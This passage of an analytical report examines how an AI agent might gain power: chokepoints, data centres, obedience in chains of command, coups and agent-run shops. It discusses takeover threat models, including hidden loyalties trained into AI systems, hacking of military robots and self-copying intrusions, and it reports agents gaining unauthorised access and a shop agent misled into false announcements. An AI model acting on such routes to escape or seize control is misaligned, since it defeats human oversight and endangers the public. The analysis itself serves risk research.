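| Oil and oil products, million barrels per day | 17.1 | 13.1, end of September |

The tracking service misses ships that switch off their transponders, as many do to avoid attack. Oil volumes held up much better than ship numbers in September, although they fell again in October. So a closure that looks almost complete on a tracking map may still let most of the oil through.

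Iran doesn't have to stop many ships to keep others away. Projectiles struck 17 tankers between 1 and 26 November. If about 33 ships a day crossed with American help, there were roughly 850 crossings in that period, and about 2 percent ended in a strike. At that rate, a ship that crossed 20 times a year would have about a one-in-three chance of being hit at least once. Tankers may face a higher risk than other ships. Insurers set their premiums to reflect the risk, and on 26 November about 218 commercial vessels were anchored east of the strait.

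Iran also wants to set the rules for shipping. It requires ships to get permits from a new Persian Gulf Strait Authority, and its foreign minister said in October that the old routes and arrangements would not return, according to Shafaq News' *UKMTO* (2026). The US Navy protects ships on a southern route that Iran calls unauthorised. Iran has found it much easier to attack ships than to get them all to apply for permits.

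Oil companies have adapted by using American protection and pipelines that bypass the strait. Iran has had fewer ways round the American blockade, which had turned back 147 vessels by 10 November, according to Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*. But Iran has kept trading with its neighbours by land. ETV Bharat's *Iran Says 3 Tankers Struck Mines In Strait Of Hormuz* (2026) reports that these neighbours have closed their border crossings only sporadically, despite American threats of sanctions.

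In September, negotiators discussed a phased deal that would begin with Iran reopening the strait and the United States lifting its blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. This is the problem of assurances again, since either side could resume its blockade after the other had complied. In early December, the strait was still severely restricted. Both sides had shown that they could inflict large losses through it, but neither had obtained a lasting settlement.

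### Data centres and computing capacity

Cloud companies rent out computers in large data centres and can cut off a customer remotely. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Replacing email is fairly easy, but a company that has built its accounts and factory software around one cloud provider may need months to move.

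Computing capacity for AI is more concentrated than ordinary office computing. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that, in March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset, and China had about 15 percent. Companies owned around 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019. The largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and companies have built much larger data centres since then, so these shares are a rough guide at best.

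The national shares also depend on where the computers are, but location doesn't determine who can use them. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates may belong to an American company and run on Emirati electricity. The US government can use export controls to restrict which chips go there, and a customer in a third country may do most of the computing.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a country's independence as the share of its computing capacity that it controls itself. A country with 10 units of its own and 30 from abroad would score 25 percent. If foreign suppliers cut it off, it would lose three-quarters of its capacity, but its score would rise to 100 percent. The measure is useful only alongside total capacity, which Clancy and Naugle also track.

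An agent can run only as many chips as it can power and cool. Clancy and Naugle give a typical range of 30 to 100 kilowatts for a rack of AI servers, and many older data centres can't supply or cool such racks. If an agent has 100,000 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it needs 150 megawatts to run them all. If the grid can provide only 90 megawatts, the agent can run 60,000 of them, and buying more of the same chips won't increase its computing power. New power lines and generators often take longer to build than the data centre.

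This dependence leaves several places to attack. On 1 March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing outages in the region. In April, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre project, but had not done so when Clancy and Naugle wrote. The attacks show that a country can stop others from using a data centre without having access to its software. But a few drones may not be able to disable a large network for long, since customers with copies of their data elsewhere can carry on if spare computers are available.

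Data centres may become more attractive targets as AI becomes more important to military strength. The MINT Lab review describes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain a decisive lead. An agent that relied on a few very large data centres would then have to defend them as well as power them.

### Breaking into a system and running it

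Gaining access to a computer system, disrupting it and controlling it are different things. An intruder with access may be able to read files or send commands. Disrupting the system means making it fail or become unreliable. Controlling it means getting it to do what the intruder wants for as long as the intruder's plan requires.

Disrupting infrastructure is usually easier than controlling it, because a complicated system can fail in many ways but works only if many things go right together. Farrell and Newman describe how a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near Egypt in 2008, leaving large parts of the Middle East and South Asia without internet service. Such an accident could not have rerouted the traffic or let anyone read it.

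A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose a system has n essential parts, and an intruder has a chance p of taking over each one, independently of the others. Taking over any part is enough to stop the system, but running it requires all of them:

chance of disruption = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ  and  chance of control = pⁿ

Suppose a system has ten parts and an intruder has an independent 30 percent chance of taking over each one. If taking over any one part is enough to disrupt the system, the chance of disruption is 97 percent, but the chance of controlling the system by taking over all ten is only about six in a million. If every part has an independent backup that the intruder must also take over, the chance of disruption falls to 61 percent. The gap between disruption and control narrows if all the parts use the same software or are managed through one administrator account, because an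 intruder who gets into one part may then get into all of them.

Even an intruder who takes over every part of an infrastructure system needs to know how it works and what its operators normally do. The operators can also notice the intrusion and respond. In December 2015, intruders used the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies to cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. In 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. They never controlled the pipeline, but the company shut it down for several days as a precaution.

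In 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to order transfers of almost $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of the orders, partly because some of the details looked wrong, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The theft required only a few convincing messages over one weekend, whereas an agent that wanted to use the payment system for twenty years would have to keep its orders convincing every day.

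AI might make intrusions harder to remove. The MINT Lab review summarises an argument by Dubber and Lazar that autonomous programs could copy themselves across many devices and rebuild after defenders delete some of the copies. They think the main work left in building such programs is combining existing tools. These programs would make disruption last longer, but they wouldn't by themselves give an intruder control over physical equipment. An intruder might stop a fishing port by locking its cranes and erasing its schedules, but to run the port it would still need crane drivers, pilots and mechanics who came to work and did what it asked.

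## The people and organisations that carry out orders

Before a patrol ship seizes a trawler, the agent's order must pass through a fleet commander, a squadron commander, a captain, a lieutenant and a boarding crew. Any of them can delay it, misunderstand it or do only the easy part. If each of the five does what the agent intended 90 percent of the time, the order has about a 59 percent chance of being carried out as planned.

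The agent can offer its officers bonuses or threaten them with dismissal. But then someone has to pay the bonuses and enforce the dismissals, and the agent needs those people to obey as well.

### Why rulers depend on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked why a few people can so easily govern many. The many could always overpower their rulers, so he concluded that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of military tyrannies, since a Roman emperor might force unarmed subjects to obey against their will, but his guards' obedience depended on what they believed.

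Hume argued that government rests mainly on people's beliefs that it is useful to everyone, that it has a right to rule and that people have a right to their property. He treated fear and the hope of reward as secondary. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by himself, so everyone else fears him because they expect others to obey him.

*On Violence*, by the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), uses the word "power" for people's ability to act together. This power belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. Violence relies on weapons and other tools, so a few people can do a great deal of it. A government is always better armed than a rebellion, but that helps it only while soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, for example, weapons changed hands within hours.

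Arendt claimed that violence can destroy power in her sense but never create it. Soldiers can break up a fishing cooperative, for example, but they can't force its members to trust one another enough to run it. If Gandhi had faced Stalin instead of the British, she wrote, the result would have been massacre and submission.

Part of this claim is true by definition, because she defines power as something that depends on support. Her historical claim, that no government has ever relied on violence alone, is easier to test. She points out that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She allows for one possible exception, an army of robot soldiers that would let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

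### How many supporters a ruler must keep

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain how many people a ruler has to keep happy. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the selectorate from the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly all adult citizens and the coalition is a majority of voters. In a one-party state, they might be the party's members and its central committee.

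The larger a ruler's coalition, the more he gains from policies that benefit everyone. Suppose he has 600 to spend, and can either divide it among his coalition or build roads worth 2 to every citizen. If the coalition has 100 members, each would get 6 in cash and prefer that to the roads, but if it has 1,000, each would get only 0.6 and prefer the roads. The ruler should choose roads once he needs more than 300 supporters.

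The size of the selectorate affects how loyal these supporters are. If a rival would choose 100 new supporters at random from 200 eligible people, a supporter who deserts the ruler has a 50 percent chance of joining the new coalition. If 10,000 people are eligible, the chance is 1 percent, so the ruler can keep supporters loyal with smaller payments. This reasoning assumes that supporters are interchangeable, but the general who commands the capital's garrison is much harder to replace than most.

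Rulers also have to worry about people outside the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a leader who fears a revolution can suppress freedoms that help people organise, or can offer the public more benefits. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. A government funded by oil can ban meetings and still collect its revenue, whereas one that taxes workers may lose income if the ban makes their work harder.

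A small coalition can be cheap for the fishing agent to win over, but its support doesn't ensure that captains will obey a fishing ban. If a ban would cost a country 1,000 a year but only 10 of that would fall on the ruler's coalition, a payment of 15 might persuade the ruler to announce it. The captains who bear the other 990 would receive nothing, so they would still have a strong reason to keep fishing.

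### Carrying out a decision across a territory

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes a ruler's freedom to decide from the state's ability to carry out the decision. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann compares despotic rulers to the Red Queen in *Alice*, who could have anyone beheaded if the person was within reach.

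| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial, such as ancient Rome and Persia | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Modern democracies can take income tax before wages reach the worker, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850, but their leaders still can't seize a rival's house or ignore the courts without causing a crisis. Mann also suggests that authoritarian states lose some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic power. Neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

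Infrastructural power grew out of literacy, coins and standard measures, faster transport and communication, and a division of labour among officials. None of these belongs only to states, so a company or an AI system could use them too. But they don't by themselves provide an official in every fishing village whom people expect to obey. The fishing agent will probably have to rely on governments for such officials, and countries with low infrastructural power may have few of them.

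States also rely on capacities that belong to private firms. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but that it also lets private firms influence the state. A state that relies on a company's network gives the company a chance to object.

### Patel on authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes less from clever scheming than from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate. His example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, not because he is the best planner on Earth.

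Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is more likely than one AI system outwitting the world.

His examples show that scientific ability alone doesn't bring power. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in Carlsmith's sense, which includes the strategy and persuasion a politician needs to gain office. Patel grants that an AI system could have a politician's skills, but he doubts that training systems for tasks such as coding will give them much power.

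One reader replied to Patel that groups of AI systems may cooperate better than people, because a system can copy itself and share what it has learned. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, imagined thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals in ways people would struggle to notice or prevent. If each of five copies in a chain of command carried out its instructions 99 percent of the time, the whole chain would carry out an order about 95 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the agent's officers.

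That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies that share a flaw may all make the same mistake without noticing it. They also need the same goals, and shared training doesn't guarantee this once they have different tasks and information. Even if the copies cooperate perfectly, a harbour master has no more reason to obey a thousand of them than one. The reply is therefore strongest for work the copies can do by themselves.

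### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they had formal command of the army, the police and the security service. They isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, called for resistance from the republic's parliament building. Tens of thousands of people gathered around it, and a few tank crews joined them. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the second night with paratroopers, interior ministry troops and Alpha, a KGB special forces unit. Alpha's officers decided not to take part, other units also held back, and the assault never happened. The defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow the next day, and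 the coup collapsed.

Participants later disagreed about whether the plotters ever gave a final order to attack. After the coup failed, officers had good reason to exaggerate their resistance. Whoever refused first, the plotters had far more weapons than the people at the parliament but couldn't get the necessary units to use them.

Officers might wait to join a coup even if they think it will probably succeed. Suppose a commander gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 100 by joining one that fails and loses 20 by staying out of one that succeeds. He should join only if he thinks the coup has more than about a 77 percent chance of success. At 70 percent he stays out, which lowers the chance of success for everyone else. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain from the first hour.

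### A supplier's terms of use

Armed forces also depend on companies, which can refuse to allow certain uses of their products. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the AI company Anthropic of endangering national security after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over concerns that the military could use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

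On 3 March, Hegseth used two different laws to exclude Anthropic's products from the defence department's supply chain. Anthropic challenged both decisions:

- In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

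Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court judges thought the department could reasonably worry about a model failing to cooperate during an operation, when lives might depend on it. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The court didn't say that Anthropic meant any harm, and the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

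Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had later resolved the cases in which Claude refused tasks. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

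Unlike mutineers, Anthropic set its conditions in advance, and the department could look for another supplier. By Dahl's measure, a supplier that refuses has little power over an operation if a competitor will provide the same service. The designation could also discourage other suppliers from setting conditions, because they would risk losing government contractors as customers.

### How automation could remove the need for obedience

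Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state without winning over soldiers and officials. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, all far beyond what existed when it was written. It describes three ways such systems would increase the risk of a coup.

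Developers could openly train systems to obey whoever runs an institution. In one scenario, a military hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that a soldier might have refused.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with obedient systems and tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on, until it reached systems the army buys. When Forethought wrote about this, such hidden aims were basic and easy to discover. Inserting them also took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, but automating the research would remove most of those colleagues.

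A few executives or officials might keep exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to hack military robots, many of which might share the same weaknesses, or to design and build weapons in secret. They might also break into a system that advises officers and use it to tell them all that a coup already has the army's support. That could push every commander past the 77 percent threshold at once.

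A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Automation could also make rulers less dependent on the public for money. A government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies, like one that can fund itself from oil, has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

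The argument rests mainly on scenarios, so it can't show how likely such a coup is. But it seems right about the missing check. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 depended on people who could refuse to move, and a fully loyal robot force would have no such people.

### Safeguards and objections

| Risk | Safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|
| Systems obey one leader | Train systems to follow the law, and let no individual command enough of them for a coup |
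| Hidden loyalties | Use AI from several independent companies to develop military systems, and give outside auditors access to the models and their training data |
| Hacking | Use the most capable systems to strengthen defences before deploying military AI widely |
| Secret weapons programmes | Require substantial government oversight of AI-enabled weapons research |
| Exclusive access | Share strategic capabilities with company staff, auditors and several branches of government |

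Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes that some will survive because other powerful people would object, and because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also acknowledges that a system may not be able to tell which side is acting legally in a constitutional crisis.

The Anthropic dispute casts doubt on one reason for the paper's optimism, which is that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own. The US defence department disliked Anthropic's terms and responded by excluding the company. A military that sees refusal as a danger to its soldiers may also resist buying systems that can refuse illegal orders. Restrictions would be harder to escape if every leading company had similar ones or if the law required them.

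Another objection is that human soldiers are not a very reliable check. People carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Automated systems that actually followed the law could make coups harder. So the risk depends on whose instructions take priority and whether anyone else can verify this.

A third disagreement is about what happens after the coup. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that ordinary people had influence when states needed large armies of riflemen, and that robot soldiers could free states from the need for popular support. A commenter replied that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people to accept the government, and that no number of robots could protect mines from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel it. The essay's defenders answered that a ruler living off mines and automated factories would need much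 less from the population.

They disagree mainly about how much of the economy will still need people and how much killing a ruler would accept. As long as ports need crane drivers and power stations need engineers, strikes can hurt a ruler even if soldiers never disobey. Forethought expects robots to take over that work too, and cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 to under $1 an hour. That estimate covers only cost, and robots would first have to be able to do the jobs.

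A would-be ruler also has to trust the machines. If auditors struggle to find hidden loyalties, the ruler may too, and the company that supplied the robots might have made them loyal to someone else. Systems with goals of their own might help with the coup and then take power themselves. A ruler who understood these risks might keep some human guards, and would then have to consider their opinions again.

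## What AI systems can obtain and use

An AI system that set out to enforce the fishing ban itself would start with no ships, crews or bank account of its own. People might give it authority over these resources. It might also earn money, persuade people to help, enter computer systems without permission or run its own production. The evidence for these routes ranges from controlled experiments to conjecture.

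### Authority that people delegate

In April 2026, a San Francisco start-up called Andon Labs opened a shop managed by an AI agent named Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock, set prices and planned shifts. It also interviewed job applicants, and it found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them (bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying Bloomberg).

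An AI system can already spend money and direct people's work if someone lets it. But Andon Labs was the legal employer, and its staff handled personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancelled a shift. Luna could use these resources but did not own them, and the company could take them back at any time.

Luna, an AI store manager, was a weak boss. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes an employee who described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

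People can also trick an agent into misusing its authority. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by another Claude-based agent, Claudius. Claudius held a vote on a name for a second agent that would be its chief executive. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job, so Anthropic had to overrule it.

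None of these experiments shows an AI system keeping its authority after the people who granted it wanted it back. Keeping authority would probably be easier for a system that ran a country's ports if no one else still knew how to run them.

### Money earned by running a business

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius lost money. It sold products below cost and told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?*

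For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The AI chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

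Customers could also exploit Claudius. Wilkins reports in Futurism that the agent declared everything in the machine free during a trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which the newspaper ended after three weeks.

Running a shop on a city street has proved harder than running one in a friendly office:

| Measure | Luna's shop, April to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 |
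| Budget left | Just over $60,000 |
| Revenue | About $20,000 |
| Cost of the AI | About $20,000 |

Revenue of $20,000 over five months is about $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

The real loss was probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the budget. If the revenue went back into the budget, Luna spent about $60,000. Five months' rent would take $37,500 of that and the AI another $20,000, leaving only $2,500 for stock, decoration and wages. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some costs separately.

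The shop would still have lost money if the AI had cost 90 percent less. The AI bill would have fallen from $20,000 to $2,000, but the rent alone was nearly twice the revenue.

Andon Labs also has an AI agent, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that the AI often costs at least as much as the café takes in. Mona once ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to the link blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

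These results are weak evidence of how much money AI systems could make if they tried. Many new shops with human managers also fail, and Andon Labs did not open one for comparison. It set up Luna's shop to learn about AI rather than to make a profit, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson says that more ruthless models earned more in tests. An AI system might also do much better selling software or other services that need no shop.

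A single profitable shop would earn too little to fund a navy. With a profit of $50,000 a year, it would need a thousand years to pay for one $50 million patrol ship. Ten thousand such shops could pay for the ship in about five weeks, and an AI system can copy itself far more easily than a human manager can. But the copies would also need 10,000 leases and enough customers for all the shops.

### People persuaded

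The evidence that AI systems can persuade people is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems changed people's views on political issues more than champion debaters, professional fundraisers or the winners of an online persuasion tournament did.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people each had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professionals from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. A control group chatted about something unrelated. On average, people who talked to the professionals gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

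Claude was therefore about three times as effective as the professionals. The ratio is imprecise, because the professionals' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap is more certain, at 11 to 18 pence. But the donors were giving away money they had only just received, and the professionals were typing instead of meeting people in person.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to be how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

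Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on political views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

A short-lived change of mind may be enough if the agent only needs a signature on a twenty-year lease for a harbour. It won't keep a captain in port for twenty years unless the agent keeps talking to him, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would work. The captain could also lose his income, whereas the donors could lose at most £1.

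Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system still has to reach people and hold their attention. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve outside a paid study. They also note that the companies controlling the models could decide which positions the models argue for. Much of the power from AI persuasion may therefore go to those companies and their customers rather than to the AI systems.

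### Machines that still need people

In 2026, some AI agents gained access to real computer systems without authorisation, but this doesn't show that they could keep running on other people's computers for years. The owners could still disconnect the machines, and people would still have to power and repair them.

This dependence was one of the main obstacles in a 2025 report by the research institute RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report asked whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate global warming. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the project's leader, Michael Vermeer, names four things the system would need:

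- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

Vermeer thinks a system lacking any one of them would fail. The report found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons but did not rule out the other two methods. It also predicted that if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

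Electricity would probably fail first. Power stations need fuel and operators, and crews have to repair power lines after storms. Data centres commonly keep enough diesel for only one to three days. An AI system might keep a small site running much longer on solar panels and batteries, but that site would hold only a few racks of computers, too few to run an economy.

Chips would last longer than the diesel. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, about 39 percent would still work after ten years. Software handled most of Meta's interruptions automatically, but it can't physically replace a chip.

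Making new chips depends on many more people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, employs more than 80,000. Each of the ASML machines it uses has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. New data centres also need electricians, welders and crane operators, often thousands at a single site.

An AI system would still depend on people if robots did most of this work. Suppose its power and chips require 1,000 kinds of job and robots can do 990 of them. People in any of the other ten could still stop the system. But it might need only 10,000 people instead of a million, and a workforce that small would be cheaper to pay well and easier to watch and threaten.

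An AI system might not need to replace people before taking control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that loss of control would come first, and that an AI system could then take as long as it liked. It could use people to produce what it needed, or turn some of them against the rest.

This is a good objection to treating the need for human workers as lasting protection. But it assumes the system has already gained control, which is the difficult part. Until robots could replace its engineers and guards, they could refuse to work, as they could under any ruler.

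### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how AI could stop needing human workers. At first, AI directs people and makes them more productive, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the people, and factories make more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology and full automation of mental work, such a system could double about once a year. Eventually, systems of very small machines might double in days or weeks.

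A simple example shows how the number of robots might double in about a year. Suppose a robot and its share of the mines, factories and power stations take 8,000 hours of robot labour to build, and each robot works 8,000 hours a year. Each robot can then build one copy a year. If a fifth of the robots also wear out every year, the number grows by 80 percent a year and takes about 14 months to double.

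The need for even a little human labour would eventually stop this growth. If people have to do 5 percent of the work and their number stays fixed, output can't exceed 20 times what the same people could produce by themselves.

The robot industry is growing much more slowly than this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Most of these robots do the same few tasks in factories that people designed around them, so they could not repair a power line.

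Humanoid robots could in principle do a wider range of jobs, but the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 in 2025. Thirteen doublings would bring that number to about 106 million, still a small fraction of the world's workforce of more than three billion. This would take 13 years at one doubling a year, or three months at one a week. How soon robots could reach that number therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody has measured for robots that build more robots.

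In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits set by natural resources. A shortage of mines, land or energy can slow growth however capable the robots are. These resources also have owners, so a government could stop much of the growth early by refusing to let an AI system build mines.

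### Would an AI system have to arm itself?

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that a self-improving AI system with worldwide aims would be driven to acquire military means. They define these as anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, as well as the strategies needed to win a struggle for world domination.

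Turchin and Denkenberger's argument begins with an AI system whose goals are unlimited in space or time, or at least affect the whole Earth. Such goals will conflict with those of other agents, including its creators, governments, other AI developers and other AI systems. The system therefore has a reason to gain power over these rivals, and needs weapons to do it. Turchin and Denkenberger think this applies even to a benevolent system, because it has to protect people everywhere from its rivals. Weapons would also improve the system's bargaining position even if it never used them.

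The first premise is too broad. A goal can concern the whole world without requiring power over everyone in it. The World Health Organization led a campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, with help from both the United States and the Soviet Union and without an army. Some vaccinators in South Asia used force, but far less than it would take to defeat every possible rival. The fishing ban would meet more resistance than smallpox eradication did, because many people want to fish.

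Turchin and Denkenberger support their view with the histories of Christianity and communism, which both began with benevolent aims and led to wars. These examples show that good intentions don't prevent militarisation, but not that it is inevitable, and they concern people rather than AI systems.

Whether the first system has rivals depends partly on how many developers are close to success. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that will succeed at random times within one year, and put the typical gap between the first two at about eight hours, which is roughly the average; the median is about six hours. With ten teams, the average gap would be about 33 days, which might or might not be long enough for the first system to get far ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence.

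Even an AI system with rivals may do better by making a deal than by going to war. Suppose a deal with a government would give it 60 units of resources, while a war would use up 15 units and give it 100 if it won and nothing if it lost. It should fight only if its chance of winning is above 75 percent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which Turchin and Denkenberger cite, also suggests that a deal can be better than war.

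But the system may want weapons even if it prefers a deal. Suppose two AI systems are dividing something worth 100, and arming costs each of them 10:

| | The other does not arm | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 50 | 30 |
| Arm | 60 | 40 |

Each system does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 40, although each could have had 50 if neither had armed. They could avoid this if each could verify that the other was unarmed. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a proposal for AI systems to show each other their source code, but point out that the code could be fake.

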